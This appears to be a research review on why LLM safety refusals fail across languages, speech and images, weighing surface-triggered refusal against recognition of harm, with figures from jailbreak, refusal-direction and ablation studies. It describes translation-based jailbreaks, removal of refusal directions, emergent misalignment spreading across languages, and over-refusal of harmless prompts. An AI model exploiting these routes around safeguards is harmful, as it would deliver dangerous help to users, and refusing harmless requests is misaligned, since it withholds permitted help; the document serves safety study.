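# What safety failures across languages and input types imply for learning values through a shared representation

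## Safety training, input channels and shared representations

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train most of these models to refuse harmful requests, such as for instructions on poisoning someone. However, a model may refuse a request in English text but answer it in Yoruba, in a voice recording or in a photograph of a written note. The form in which a request reaches the model is its channel. A cross-channel safety failure occurs when a model refuses a harmful request in one channel but answers it in another.

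These failures matter to people who use such systems in languages other than English, and they also bear on what safety training teaches. Training may teach a surface-conditioned policy, in which features of the trained channels trigger the behaviour regardless of what the request means. Or it may teach a value over an abstract concept, here a disposition to respond to harm wherever the model recognises it. "Value" here refers only to how a system behaves, not to feelings or beliefs. Both can produce the same refusals in the channels that developers trained on.

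### How a model gets its safety behaviour

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text in many languages, mostly from the web, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. Pretraining gives the model its knowledge and its command of languages, but does not reliably teach it to refuse requests. Developers then fine-tune the model on example requests paired with good responses, including refusals. Preference training follows. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is trained further to produce responses that the second model rates highly.

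Pretraining and safety training do not cover the same languages. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that models acquire their multilingual ability in pretraining, and that the later safety stage does not properly regulate it. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and found that developers had designed most methods for English and a few other well-resourced languages. These methods need large amounts of annotated examples and human feedback, neither of which exists for most of the world's languages.

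Developers usually add image and speech input later still. They commonly start from a text model and attach an encoder, which converts a picture or a sound into the kind of numerical input the text model already handles. Refusal training in text may therefore never have shaped how the model handles images. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason fine-tuning on images protected models against image-based attacks better than fine-tuning on text did. That explanation is an interpretation of a comparison between training runs, and the paper's experiments did not observe it inside the models.

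Two 2023 studies found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers more often in low-resource languages. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reports that the model gave harmful answers to under 1% of harmful requests in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu, and that 79% of the requests got a harmful answer in at least one of four low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3.60% of requests in high-resource languages other than English and 10.16% in low-resource ones, which they defined as languages with less than 0.1% of the text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web.

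Those numbers apply to the models tested at the time. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of newer closed models on the prompts from Deng's group. Unsafe-response rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%, and 22 of the configurations did worst in English. A channel gap, the difference in unsafe-response rate between two channels, can therefore go in either direction.

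### Activations, layers and directions

A language model processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer, every token (a word or word fragment) has an activation: a list of numbers, often thousands long, which the next layer updates. Geometrically the list is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Single numbers in the list seldom mean anything on their own, but directions in the space often do. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, write an activation *x* as a sum:

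*x* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *v*ᵢ + *ε*(*x*)

Each *v*ᵢ is a direction that represents a feature of the input, such as a plural noun. The number *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the strength of that feature in the input *x*, and is zero for nearly all features. The remaining terms are a constant and an error. Brinkmann's group looked for features that represent grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense in two eight-billion-parameter models, and found that languages shared up to half of the most influential ones. One feature ranked among the most influential in all 15 gender-marking languages they studied. When they removed the features shared by at least two languages, the accuracy of classifiers that predict grammatical concepts from the activations fell close to chance.

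Researchers can also define a harmfulness direction, which is the line from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. A request's harmfulness score is how far its activation lies along this line.

### What makes a representation shared

A shared representation is internal activity that is similar for inputs with the same meaning, whatever their channel. Raw similarity between two long lists of activation values is hard to interpret, so Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested whether an English sentence lies closer to its own Chinese translation than to an unrelated Chinese sentence. Over 5,260 sentence pairs it did, most clearly in the middle layers. They found comparable patterns for images and audio. They also used English words to alter the middle-layer activations while a model was processing another kind of input. The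 output changed as expected from the English words, so later layers do use the shared representation.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) followed the process layer by layer in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. A cross-layer transcoder is a separate network that imitates part of a language model. Each layer of the model contains a block that transforms every token's activation. The transcoder converts the block's input into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and uses them to rebuild the block outputs at that layer and the layers after it. Researchers can then trace which features feed into which others.

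Harrasse's group gave every feature a multilingual score. They took the text sequences that activated the feature most strongly, calculated the share *p* in each of five languages, and computed the entropy −Σ *p* log *p*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that responds only to German scores 0, one split evenly between English and French scores about 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1. Average scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. This pattern held whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text, and also in a model trained on no English.

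Language-specific decoding occurred in the late layers, where a few features are active on more than half of the tokens in one language. Switching off one language's late features and adding those of another shifted the model's predictions substantially towards words in the other language. The early layers also differed between languages. The tokenizer tends to split Arabic words into small fragments, and the first layers use much of their capacity to reassemble them.

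This evidence is suggestive but indirect on the question of safety, because a model could share its representation of "autumn" across languages without sharing its representation of harm. The test sentences were about seasons, weekdays, opposites and drinking tea. The five languages were English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, none of them low-resource by the Common Crawl measure. The models the group trained were tiny by current standards, though a model with a billion parameters behaved similarly. The four-layer models lacked the pattern, which the group takes as a sign that a model must reach a minimum size to show it.

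### A schema for refusal

This schema is much simpler than any real model. The model turns a request *x* into a representation *h*(*x*), computes a score *s* = *w* · *h*(*x*), where *w* is a direction in activation space, and refuses when *s* exceeds a threshold *t*. The readout is the step from an internal signal of harm to the decision to refuse. In English text, harmless requests might score around 1 and harmful ones around 8, with the threshold at 5 (all three numbers are invented), so the model refuses as its developers intended. In Yoruba, this process can fail in three places.

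**The representation.** The activations for harmful and harmless Yoruba requests may hardly differ. Both score around 1, and no choice of *w* or *t* would separate them, because the activations lack the necessary information.

**The score.** The activations for harmful and harmless requests may differ clearly, but along a direction other than *w*. If the English score of 8 came almost entirely from features of typical English phrasing, a harmful Yoruba request would again score around 1, even though another direction in the same space would distinguish it from harmless ones.

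Harmful Yoruba requests may score around 4 and harmless ones around −3. Both scores are four points lower than in English, so the gap between them is the same, but the harmful requests now fall below the refusal threshold of 5. Lowering the threshold to 1 would restore the refusals.

Real measurements do not always fit neatly into one of these. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, took the harmfulness direction from English and measured how much of it survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Less than 10% survived for most pairs of model and language, though about 27% did for Swahili in a Llama model. The representation of harm could be missing, or it could lie along a different direction from the English one, and measuring along the English direction alone cannot distinguish the two. *Decided Upstream, Written Late*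 (2026) reports a more hopeful result for English and several Indian languages in one model. The harm directions of English and the Indian languages nearly coincided in the middle layers, with a cosine of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical.

The best support for the threshold account comes from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), which tested three models in 23 languages, including Yoruba. In low-resource languages, a harmfulness direction taken from high-resource languages still scored most harmful requests above harmless ones, but the harmful requests scored lower than in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. However, the models failed to refuse some requests even after the researchers artificially raised their scores. The readout in a real model involves more than comparing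 one score with one threshold. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the activity that produces the refusal is nearly at right angles to the harm direction and is strongest in later layers.

### One request in four channels

A person who wants to know how to poison a neighbour's dog can type the question in English or Yoruba, say it aloud in English, or send a photograph of it written on paper. Suppose the developers trained refusals only in English text.

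| Channel | Prediction of a surface-conditioned policy | Prediction of a value over an abstract concept |
|---|---|---|
| English text | Refusal | Refusal |
| Yoruba text | An answer, if the model knows enough Yoruba to give one | Refusal, if the model recognises the harm |
| English speech | Refusal only if the encoder's output activates the features that English text activates | Refusal, if the model recognises the harm |
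| Photograph of the written question | Refusal only if the encoder's output activates the features that English text activates | Refusal, if the model recognises the harm |

The speech and image rows show why a refusal in a new channel is weak evidence that a model has learned a value. An encoder that represents spoken English much like typed English would carry over the surface triggers for refusal along with the meaning. Speech models hold up fairly well on spoken requests. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a test suite with matched text and audio, found that models refuse harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. They did worse when the words were innocent and the danger lay in the speaker's voice or the background sound. Frontier models could usually identify the cue when asked about it, and they responded appropriately when someone put it into words. Images can also separate the harm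 from the words, since a harmless sentence can accompany a picture that supplies the harmful part. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats this case as a separate problem.

The condition "if the model recognises the harm" in the right-hand column matters because a model that does not understand the Yoruba question cannot act on its meaning, so its reply is not evidence for or against its holding a value. This happens often enough to distort the rates. In the GPT-4 experiments of Yong and colleagues, two thirds of the replies to Hmong requests were nonsense, off-topic or otherwise unclear, which is partly why Hmong had a lower unsafe-response rate than Zulu. A misplaced threshold is harder to classify. The model recognises the harm but answers anyway, so by the definition above it does not hold the value in Yoruba, even though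 its failure has little to do with English phrasing.

Harmless requests also distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose another dog owner asks which garden plants could poison her dog. Her question shares most of its vocabulary with the neighbour's, so a surface-conditioned policy may well refuse this harmless request, an error called over-refusal. A model with a value over harm should answer it helpfully. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) apply this kind of contrast to automated moderation systems, which classify messages and do not converse. They tested five systems in eleven languages on messages that look alike but differ in what they do, such as the same slur used in attack and in solidarity. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated harmful from harmless messages less accurately than individual native speakers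 did.

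## The view that safety behaviour is tied to the surface of the input

The simplest explanation of a cross-channel safety failure is that safety training taught the model a surface-conditioned policy and nothing about harm itself. As an argument about values, this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that held a value over the concept of harm would apply it wherever it understood a request as harmful.
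2. The model understands the request in the second channel, because it answers competently there.
3. It does not refuse the request there.
4. Therefore, what it learned is not a value over the concept of harm.

The argument needs an extra premise, that a model which understands a harmful request also classes it as harmful. Premise 1 is about understanding a request *as harmful*, but premise 2 shows at most that the model understands the request. Someone new to a country, for example, may understand every word of a conversation and still miss that one speaker is threatening the other.

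### Mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed the usual mechanism behind this view in *Jailbroken*, as one of two reasons why safety training fails. They called it mismatched generalisation, meaning that a model's capabilities extend further than its safety training does. The model learns unusual formats and less common languages in pretraining, so it can answer a harmful request written in one of them, but it has not been trained to decline such a request. Their clearest example was an artificial encoding of English, but they also listed translation, and they took the result as a reason to be cautious about claims that safety training generalises across languages.

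Mismatched generalisation explains where a model stops refusing harmful requests. It does not show whether the model learned a value or a surface pattern for the inputs it still refuses, because a value learned from too few examples could also fail to extend to Yoruba.

Their other reason, competing objectives, is a fair objection to premise 1 in general. Developers train a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse, and the two aims can conflict. A model might value avoiding harm and still answer because helpfulness outweighed it, much as a person who values honesty may lie to spare a friend's feelings. But this does little to explain a channel gap, because the pull towards helpfulness should be about as strong in Yoruba as in English.

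### Whether a competent answer shows understanding

Premise 2 requires competent answers, but many studies count any on-topic answer as a failure. Wei and colleagues, for instance, did not grade the quality or accuracy of the replies they counted as failures. The premise is plainly false in some languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen3 32B understood 87% of prompts in Nigerian Pidgin but only 8% in Yoruba.

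*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) provides a better test because it checked, for each request, whether the model could recover the user's goal. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and with copyright requests excluded, the rate of harmful answers stayed level on requests the models understood and fell on those they did not. Misunderstanding therefore tended to lower that rate, which supports premise 2 for the harmful answers that do occur.

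The same study compared comprehension with harm across combinations of model and language. In six open-weight models, better comprehension went with more harm (*r* = 0.42). Mismatched generalisation predicts this, since a model that learns a language without learning to refuse in it can do more harm in that language. In the closed models, better comprehension went with less harm (*r* = −0.39), as expected if refusal improves with comprehension. This second correlation could be due to chance, however (*p* = 0.083).

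### From understanding a request to classing it as harmful

The best reply to the argument disputes the extra premise, because a model can read the words without grasping the harm. The clearest cases involve abusive language. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested five models on derogatory expressions in Bangla and their English counterparts. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, passed the comprehension test on 96% of the English expressions and 79% of the Bangla ones. The models tended to translate anatomical slang literally, and on one vulgar taunt they passed 20% of the time in Bangla and every time in English. Models have similar trouble when they judge other people's text. Sabadin and colleagues cite a test in 28 languages in which models had difficulty with harm that depends on context, particularly microaggressions and bias.

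These examples do not carry over easily to a request for help poisoning a dog. A model that gives working instructions in Yoruba must represent, in some form, that the dog will die. A defender of the surface view can say that such a model has the information it needs to classify the request as harmful.

But a model may have the information without classifying the request as harmful, just as a customs officer may know exactly what is in a parcel without knowing that the contents are on the prohibited list. The model may represent the poison, the dog and the outcome, but never compute the category on which its English refusals depend. Premise 1 would then not apply, because the model did not understand the request as harmful, and the failure would not show whether it holds the value.

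A defender of the surface view has a good answer to this. If the model's category covers a request in English but not its exact translation, it is closer to a concept of harmful-looking English than to the concept of harm, and a disposition to act on it is still a policy conditioned on the surface of the input. The dispute then depends on whether the model has one category of harm for all languages and input types, which is a question about its internal activity. Aziz and colleagues found that refusals fell across 23 languages while an internal signal of harm largely survived, which is a problem for the surface view.

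### Partial and reversed failures

Premise 3 holds for individual requests but seldom for a whole channel. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested the standard eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which gave harmful answers to 0.6% of harmful requests in English and 34% in Slovenian. A version without its refusal mechanism did so for 75% in English and 58% in Slovenian. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that safety training removed nearly all harmful answers in English and about two fifths in Slovenian. If the model's refusals depended only on English phrasing, the reduction in Slovenian would need another explanation, such as some safety training in Slovenian or a related language.

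Models are sometimes less safe in English than in other languages. In *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), a Llama 3.1 model gave safe answers to 55% of English prompts in a category on crime propaganda and 96.5% of the same prompts in German. On tax crime, an earlier Llama 3 model gave 100% safe answers in English and 67.7% in Italian. A manual review ruled out bad translation and faulty grading. Both results could arise if the models had learned separate triggers from whatever examples existed for each topic in each language, but not if they simply favoured English.

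### Two meanings of "shallow"

Researchers often call safety training shallow, meaning either that refusal depends on the surface of the input or that the training has changed little beyond the first few tokens of the output. Only the first meaning is a claim about channels.

The output sense comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained models with their untrained counterparts, token by token, on harmful answers to 330 instructions. At each position they computed

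*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

where *p*(*v*) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to *v* as the next token, *q*(*v*) is the probability from the untrained model, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. *D* is zero when the two models agree. For both Llama and Gemma it was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had mostly changed how a response begins.

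The opening words of a response have a large effect on what follows. Making a Llama model without safety training begin with a refusal phrase cut its unsafe-response rate from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Pretraining had already taught the model that compliance rarely follows a refusal, so safety training could take the shortcut of adjusting only the opening.

Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to training. For fine-tuning, people write examples that refuse from the first word, not answers that start harmfully and then stop. RLHF scores responses that the model itself generates. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

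Evidence of shallow output is weak support for the surface view because it doesn't show which inputs trigger the refusal. A model could open with a refusal whether the dog-poisoning question was asked in English, in Yoruba or in speech, and so be shallow only in its output. Another could reason at length before refusing, but only when asked in English.

Later work has separated the model's output from its internal signal of harm more clearly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that open the assistant's turn partway through a response and examined the activations at those markers. Activations for harmful and harmless content became easier to separate there as the response went on, so a signal of harm was available long after the model had begun to answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training in which the model assesses the request before it commits to a decision. The difference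 between the trained model and the model without this training was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision.

### How the training method changes refusal

Whether a model refuses based on wording may depend on how developers trained it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods, applying each separately to three pretrained models that had eight or nine billion parameters and no safety training. In the first method, the model imitated example responses. In the second, it imitated responses that explained why a request should be treated as safe or harmful before giving the decision. The third was a form of preference training called ORPO.

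The table gives unsafe-response rates on 420 harmful prompts, followed by over-refusal rates on 250 harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals.

| Model | No safety training | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5% / 6.0% | 34.3% / 59.6% | 6.7% / 42.8% | 1.2% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1% / 0.4% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 31.6% |
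| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% / 17.2% | 7.4% / 62.4% | 4.3% / 24.0% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

The over-refusal rates are more useful here, because a policy that responds to the surface of the input should wrongly refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. All three models often made this error when trained by plain imitation. With reasoning added, Gemma refused under 1% of the harmless prompts and complied with far fewer harmful ones. This is consistent with the model having learned to respond to what a request means. The other two models improved less. On a separate set of 2,000 harder adversarial prompts, reasoning made little difference for Llama (45.3% against 47.8%) and none for Qwen (36.6% against 35.3%).

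The training methods also changed how the models computed a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues extracted the harmfulness direction from each trained model. In all three architectures, the directions from plain imitation and preference training were closer to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers after plain imitation or preference training, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

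Nguyen and colleagues then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find the components that influenced refusal. In Llama trained by plain imitation, the largest effect came from one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After training with reasoning, it came from a block that transforms each token separately. Llama and Gemma models trained by plain imitation were especially prone to give harmful answers when a request was framed differently, such as through a role. Nguyen and colleagues link this weakness to attention heads, which earlier research describes as sensitive to particular words. This is the closest they come to a claim about the input surface, and they infer it from a match between two patterns without testing it directly.

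The comparison was also limited to models of similar size. Preference training needed a different set of 11,179 prompts, so its results mix the effect of the method with that of the data. The experiments show that the training method shapes refusal, but they did not test transfer between languages, so they do not show which method would make refusal carry over to Yoruba.

### How far English-only training carries

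Training experiments across languages test the surface view more directly. If refusal depended on the surface of English, training on English examples should have little effect on refusal in Slovak or Latvian. Krasnodębska and colleagues built the RefusEU dataset to test this in 12 European languages. Each item pairs a harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer, for use in preference training. The researchers started with two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from which other developers had removed the harmfulness direction. The test set had 1,400 requests per language.

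They trained each model on four versions of the data. The table gives the average unsafe-response rate over all 12 languages.

| Training data | Examples | 8-billion model | 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| All languages except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% |

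Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough for safety in other languages, and the results from their larger model support this. After English-only training, it gave harmful answers to 0.05% of requests in English and 19.8% in Slovenian. Its average across the six languages they class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian) was 9.1%, compared with 0.8% after training on all 12 languages.

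The smaller model does not fit the conclusion, because English-only training gave it a lower average rate than balanced training did. The paper's text nonetheless describes balanced training as best for both models. English-only training cut the smaller model's rate from 53.9% to 6.2% even in Latvian, its worst language. Transfer also worked in the other direction. Training without any English examples cut the rate in English from 74.7% to 2.5% in the smaller model and from 81.1% to 2.4% in the larger. A policy that responded only to the surface of the trained languages would not show these drops in untrained ones.

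Several features of the design weaken this evidence. The balanced set was 12 times the size of the English one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of language choice from that of data size. All 12 languages use the Latin alphabet and share many word fragments, so surface triggers could partly carry over between them. More importantly, both models had received safety training before developers removed their refusals. A few thousand English examples may have reactivated a multilingual disposition the models still had, which is easier than teaching a new one.

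The smaller model often stopped replying in the user's language after English-only training. For German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share of replies in the right language dropped by nearly 40%. This is a defect for users, but it isn't evidence for the surface view, because a model that refuses a Slovak request in the wrong language has still refused it.

Eleven further runs each trained the smaller model on a single language other than English. Training on Latvian alone left an average unsafe-response rate of about 21% across the 12 languages, against 2.5% for English alone. Related languages such as Polish and Czech, or Spanish and Portuguese, had similar results under the same training. Shared vocabulary or shared internal processing could explain this similarity. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) offers some evidence for shared processing. Languages that shared more safety-related pathways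 with high-resource languages were safer to begin with, and they lost more safety when the researchers disabled those pathways. Some refusals in these languages therefore depended on pathways that several languages share.

Results for Italian are more mixed. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, fine-tuned small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families on safety examples in English only or in English and Italian. Most models behaved less safely in Italian. English-only tuning sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse, which favours the surface view. But tuning in both languages repeatedly did worse than other remedies, so the absence of Italian examples cannot be the whole problem. Instructions in the prompt generally helped, so the models could behave more safely than they did by default without any new training.

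Fine-tuning may also weaken safety by itself, since even harmless training data can make a model more willing to answer unsafe prompts. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, studied this effect with data in nine languages and found it uneven. So a model that becomes less safe in Italian after English training has not necessarily learned a rule about English.

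### Four African languages

Oppong and colleagues use the strongest language in favour of the surface view, calling current multilingual safety training superficial. Their dataset, LoDNA, contains harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of English prompts, then rewrote each one to suit local idiom and culture. Comparing the two versions can show whether a model misses harm because the setting is unfamiliar or because it handles the language badly.

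The researchers did not train the language models themselves, which had seven or eight billion parameters. To measure how much of the English harmfulness direction, *r*ₑ, survives in another language, they compared it with the corresponding difference between harmful and harmless prompts in that language, *r*ₗ. The surviving share is

(*r*ₑ · *r*ₗ) / (*r*ₑ · *r*ₑ) × 100%

The result was 1% for literal Hausa prompts in Qwen 2.5 and −7% for Swahili in Mistral, where the negative value means that harmful prompts shifted slightly towards the English harmless side. Local rewriting had no consistent effect. The models gave a standard refusal an average probability of about 1% for both literal and localised prompts, though this measure misses refusals that use other words or an unexpected language.

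Oppong and colleagues infer that the models encode the harmful concepts without routing them to the refusal mechanism. Their main evidence is that the literal and localised versions of *r*ₗ were almost parallel, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.996. Some of that similarity arises because both versions subtract the same average for harmless prompts. The rest could reflect any difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, including their topics.

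They also point to a coherent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request. Premise 2 seems to hold in that case, but one fluent answer cannot support a general claim that the models understood. The native speakers who reviewed the outputs rated Mistral's understanding as weak in all four languages and found repetition, copied prompts and corrupted script across the models.

Oppong and colleagues say that models of this size have no explicit safety training in African languages, and they could not find a moderately resourced African language with such training to use as a control. They therefore cannot distinguish a failure of transfer from an absence of training, and they describe their evidence as correlational. The best sign that the measurements matter for behaviour is Swahili in Llama, where the surviving signal was strongest and reviewers also saw comparatively good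 refusals.

### Which authors draw a conclusion about values

Most of these researchers do not make the argument about values. Krasnodębska and colleagues attribute the failures to a gap in training data, and *LLMs Lost in Translation* attributes them to shortcomings in the safety data for particular languages. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues points to a shortage of both pretraining text and safety supervision. Wu and Brandao conclude only that safety training does not always generalise and that developers should test each language.

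Other researchers claim a mechanism for these failures. Wei and colleagues argue that safety training and capabilities extend unevenly across inputs, Qi and colleagues point to a shortcut in the output, and Nguyen and colleagues point to the components that compute a refusal. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, attributes failures to internal representations that do not map cleanly from English, so that refusal circuits activate inconsistently or not at all. Oppong and colleagues go further and reject a universal representation of harm for the languages and models they studied. This is still a claim about representations, although the word "superficial" makes it easy to read as a claim about values.

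*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) argues that preference training reinforces superficial dispositions and fails to instil genuine normative reasoning, meaning the ability to weigh norms against one another. The paper compares such models to people who follow moral rules of thumb without deliberating. Its evidence comes from requests that set helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness against each other, not from the same request made in two languages. A model could recognise harm in every language and input type but still fail to weigh norms. It could also weigh norms well in English and miss the harm in a Yoruba request. To draw the paper's conclusion from failures across languages or input types, one would still have to show that the model had classed the request as harmful before it answered.

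## The view that models recognise harm in every channel but fail to act on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have missed the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway, and the reply doesn't show which. Several research groups have looked inside models for signs that they recognise harm, and some conclude that this recognition carries over to other languages much better than refusal does. If they are right, English safety training drew on something more general than English phrasing, and safety failures across languages and input types arise mainly in the step from recognising harm to refusing.

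Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from text in different languages. The closest parallel for speech is the gap *VoxSafeBench* reports between naming a vocal cue and responding to it.

### The harmfulness direction and score

Researchers usually compute the harmfulness direction from activations *h*(*x*) at one layer and at the last token of each prompt. If *m*₁ is the average activation for harmful requests and *m*₀ the average for harmless ones, the direction is

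*v* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / ‖*m*₁ − *m*₀‖

where ‖*m*₁ − *m*₀‖ is the length of the difference. Dividing by it gives *v* a length of 1, so *v* records which way harmful requests differ from harmless ones but not by how much. The harmfulness score of a request is the projection of its activation onto this line:

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 6) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2, and the harmless average scores 2.2. A new request with the activation (3, 5) scores 5.8, which is closer to the harmful average.

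Removing this direction from a model's activations suppresses refusal, so the model itself relies on the signal.

Many papers call *v* the refusal direction. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful English requests and few harmless ones, so contrasting the two sets also contrasts requests the model is about to refuse with requests it is about to answer. A high score could therefore reflect either the harmfulness of the request or the model's impending refusal.

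*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings did not always match, and steering a model along the two corresponding directions had opposite effects in a task designed to tell them apart. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

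### One direction for fourteen languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that languages share a refusal mechanism. Its dataset, PolyRefuse, was made by translating English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate, and has 572 harmful test prompts per language. The table gives unsafe-response rates in four of the languages.

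| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.9% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 9.6% | 13.5% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Removing a direction taken from English eliminated most refusals in the other languages. Removing directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai did the same. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel. Adding the English direction cut Gemma's unsafe-response rate to 0% in most languages, and from about 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

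These results are a problem for the simplest version of the surface view. Thai and German have different scripts and little common vocabulary, so if refusal were a separate habit in each language, a direction taken from Thai prompts should not control refusal in German. But separate surface triggers could still activate one common refusal mechanism. This experiment cannot rule that out because it targets the refusal step. To compute each direction, Wang and colleagues kept only harmful prompts that the model leaned towards refusing. They then chose the layer and token position where removing the direction reduced refusal most. They describe their analysis as downstream of the point where the model identifies harm.

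The shared safety pathways in *Who Bridges Safety?* point the same way, although they make up only a sparse subset of each language's pathways.

Shared representations can also spread bad behaviour across languages. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model family with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text and then tested it in eight languages, including Hausa and Yoruba. Misaligned behaviour appeared in all eight, and was strongest in languages whose internal representations overlapped most with what appears to be a shared misalignment direction.

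### A signal that survives where refusal fails

Aziz and colleagues tested recognition more directly. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by share of Common Crawl. Ten languages were above 1%, seven were between 0.1% and 1%, and six were below 0.1%: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They used the three models that Wang and colleagues had listed, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

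The models' average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. In low-resource languages, Gemma still refused 70.3% of harmful requests, but Qwen refused only 28.8%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals there did not track harm. These figures count refusals, not harmful answers, and a garbled reply in Amharic counts as a failure to refuse.

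The researchers then computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other languages. They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores separated harmful from harmless requests. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means every harmful request outscores every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

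Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. Some languages had a high AUC but a low refusal rate. A complete lack of information about harm therefore cannot explain many of the failures. These results do not settle whether a direction that carries this information amounts to a value.

Artificially raising the low scores of harmful requests in low-resource languages restored refusal in many cases. Lower-resource languages needed a larger increase to reach their peak refusal rate, as expected if the threshold were misplaced.

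### How refusal can fail while the scores stay apart

An invented example with five harmful and five harmless requests in each language shows how a model can have a high AUC but a low refusal rate. The model refuses any request that scores above 5.

| Requests | Harmfulness scores | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5 of 5 |
| English, harmless | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 of 5 |
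| Yoruba, harmful | 0, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Yoruba, harmless | −5, −4, −3, −1, 1 | 0 of 5 |

In Yoruba, the harmful average falls from 8 to 3 and the harmless average from 1 to −2.4. Refusal of harmful requests drops from 100% to 20%.

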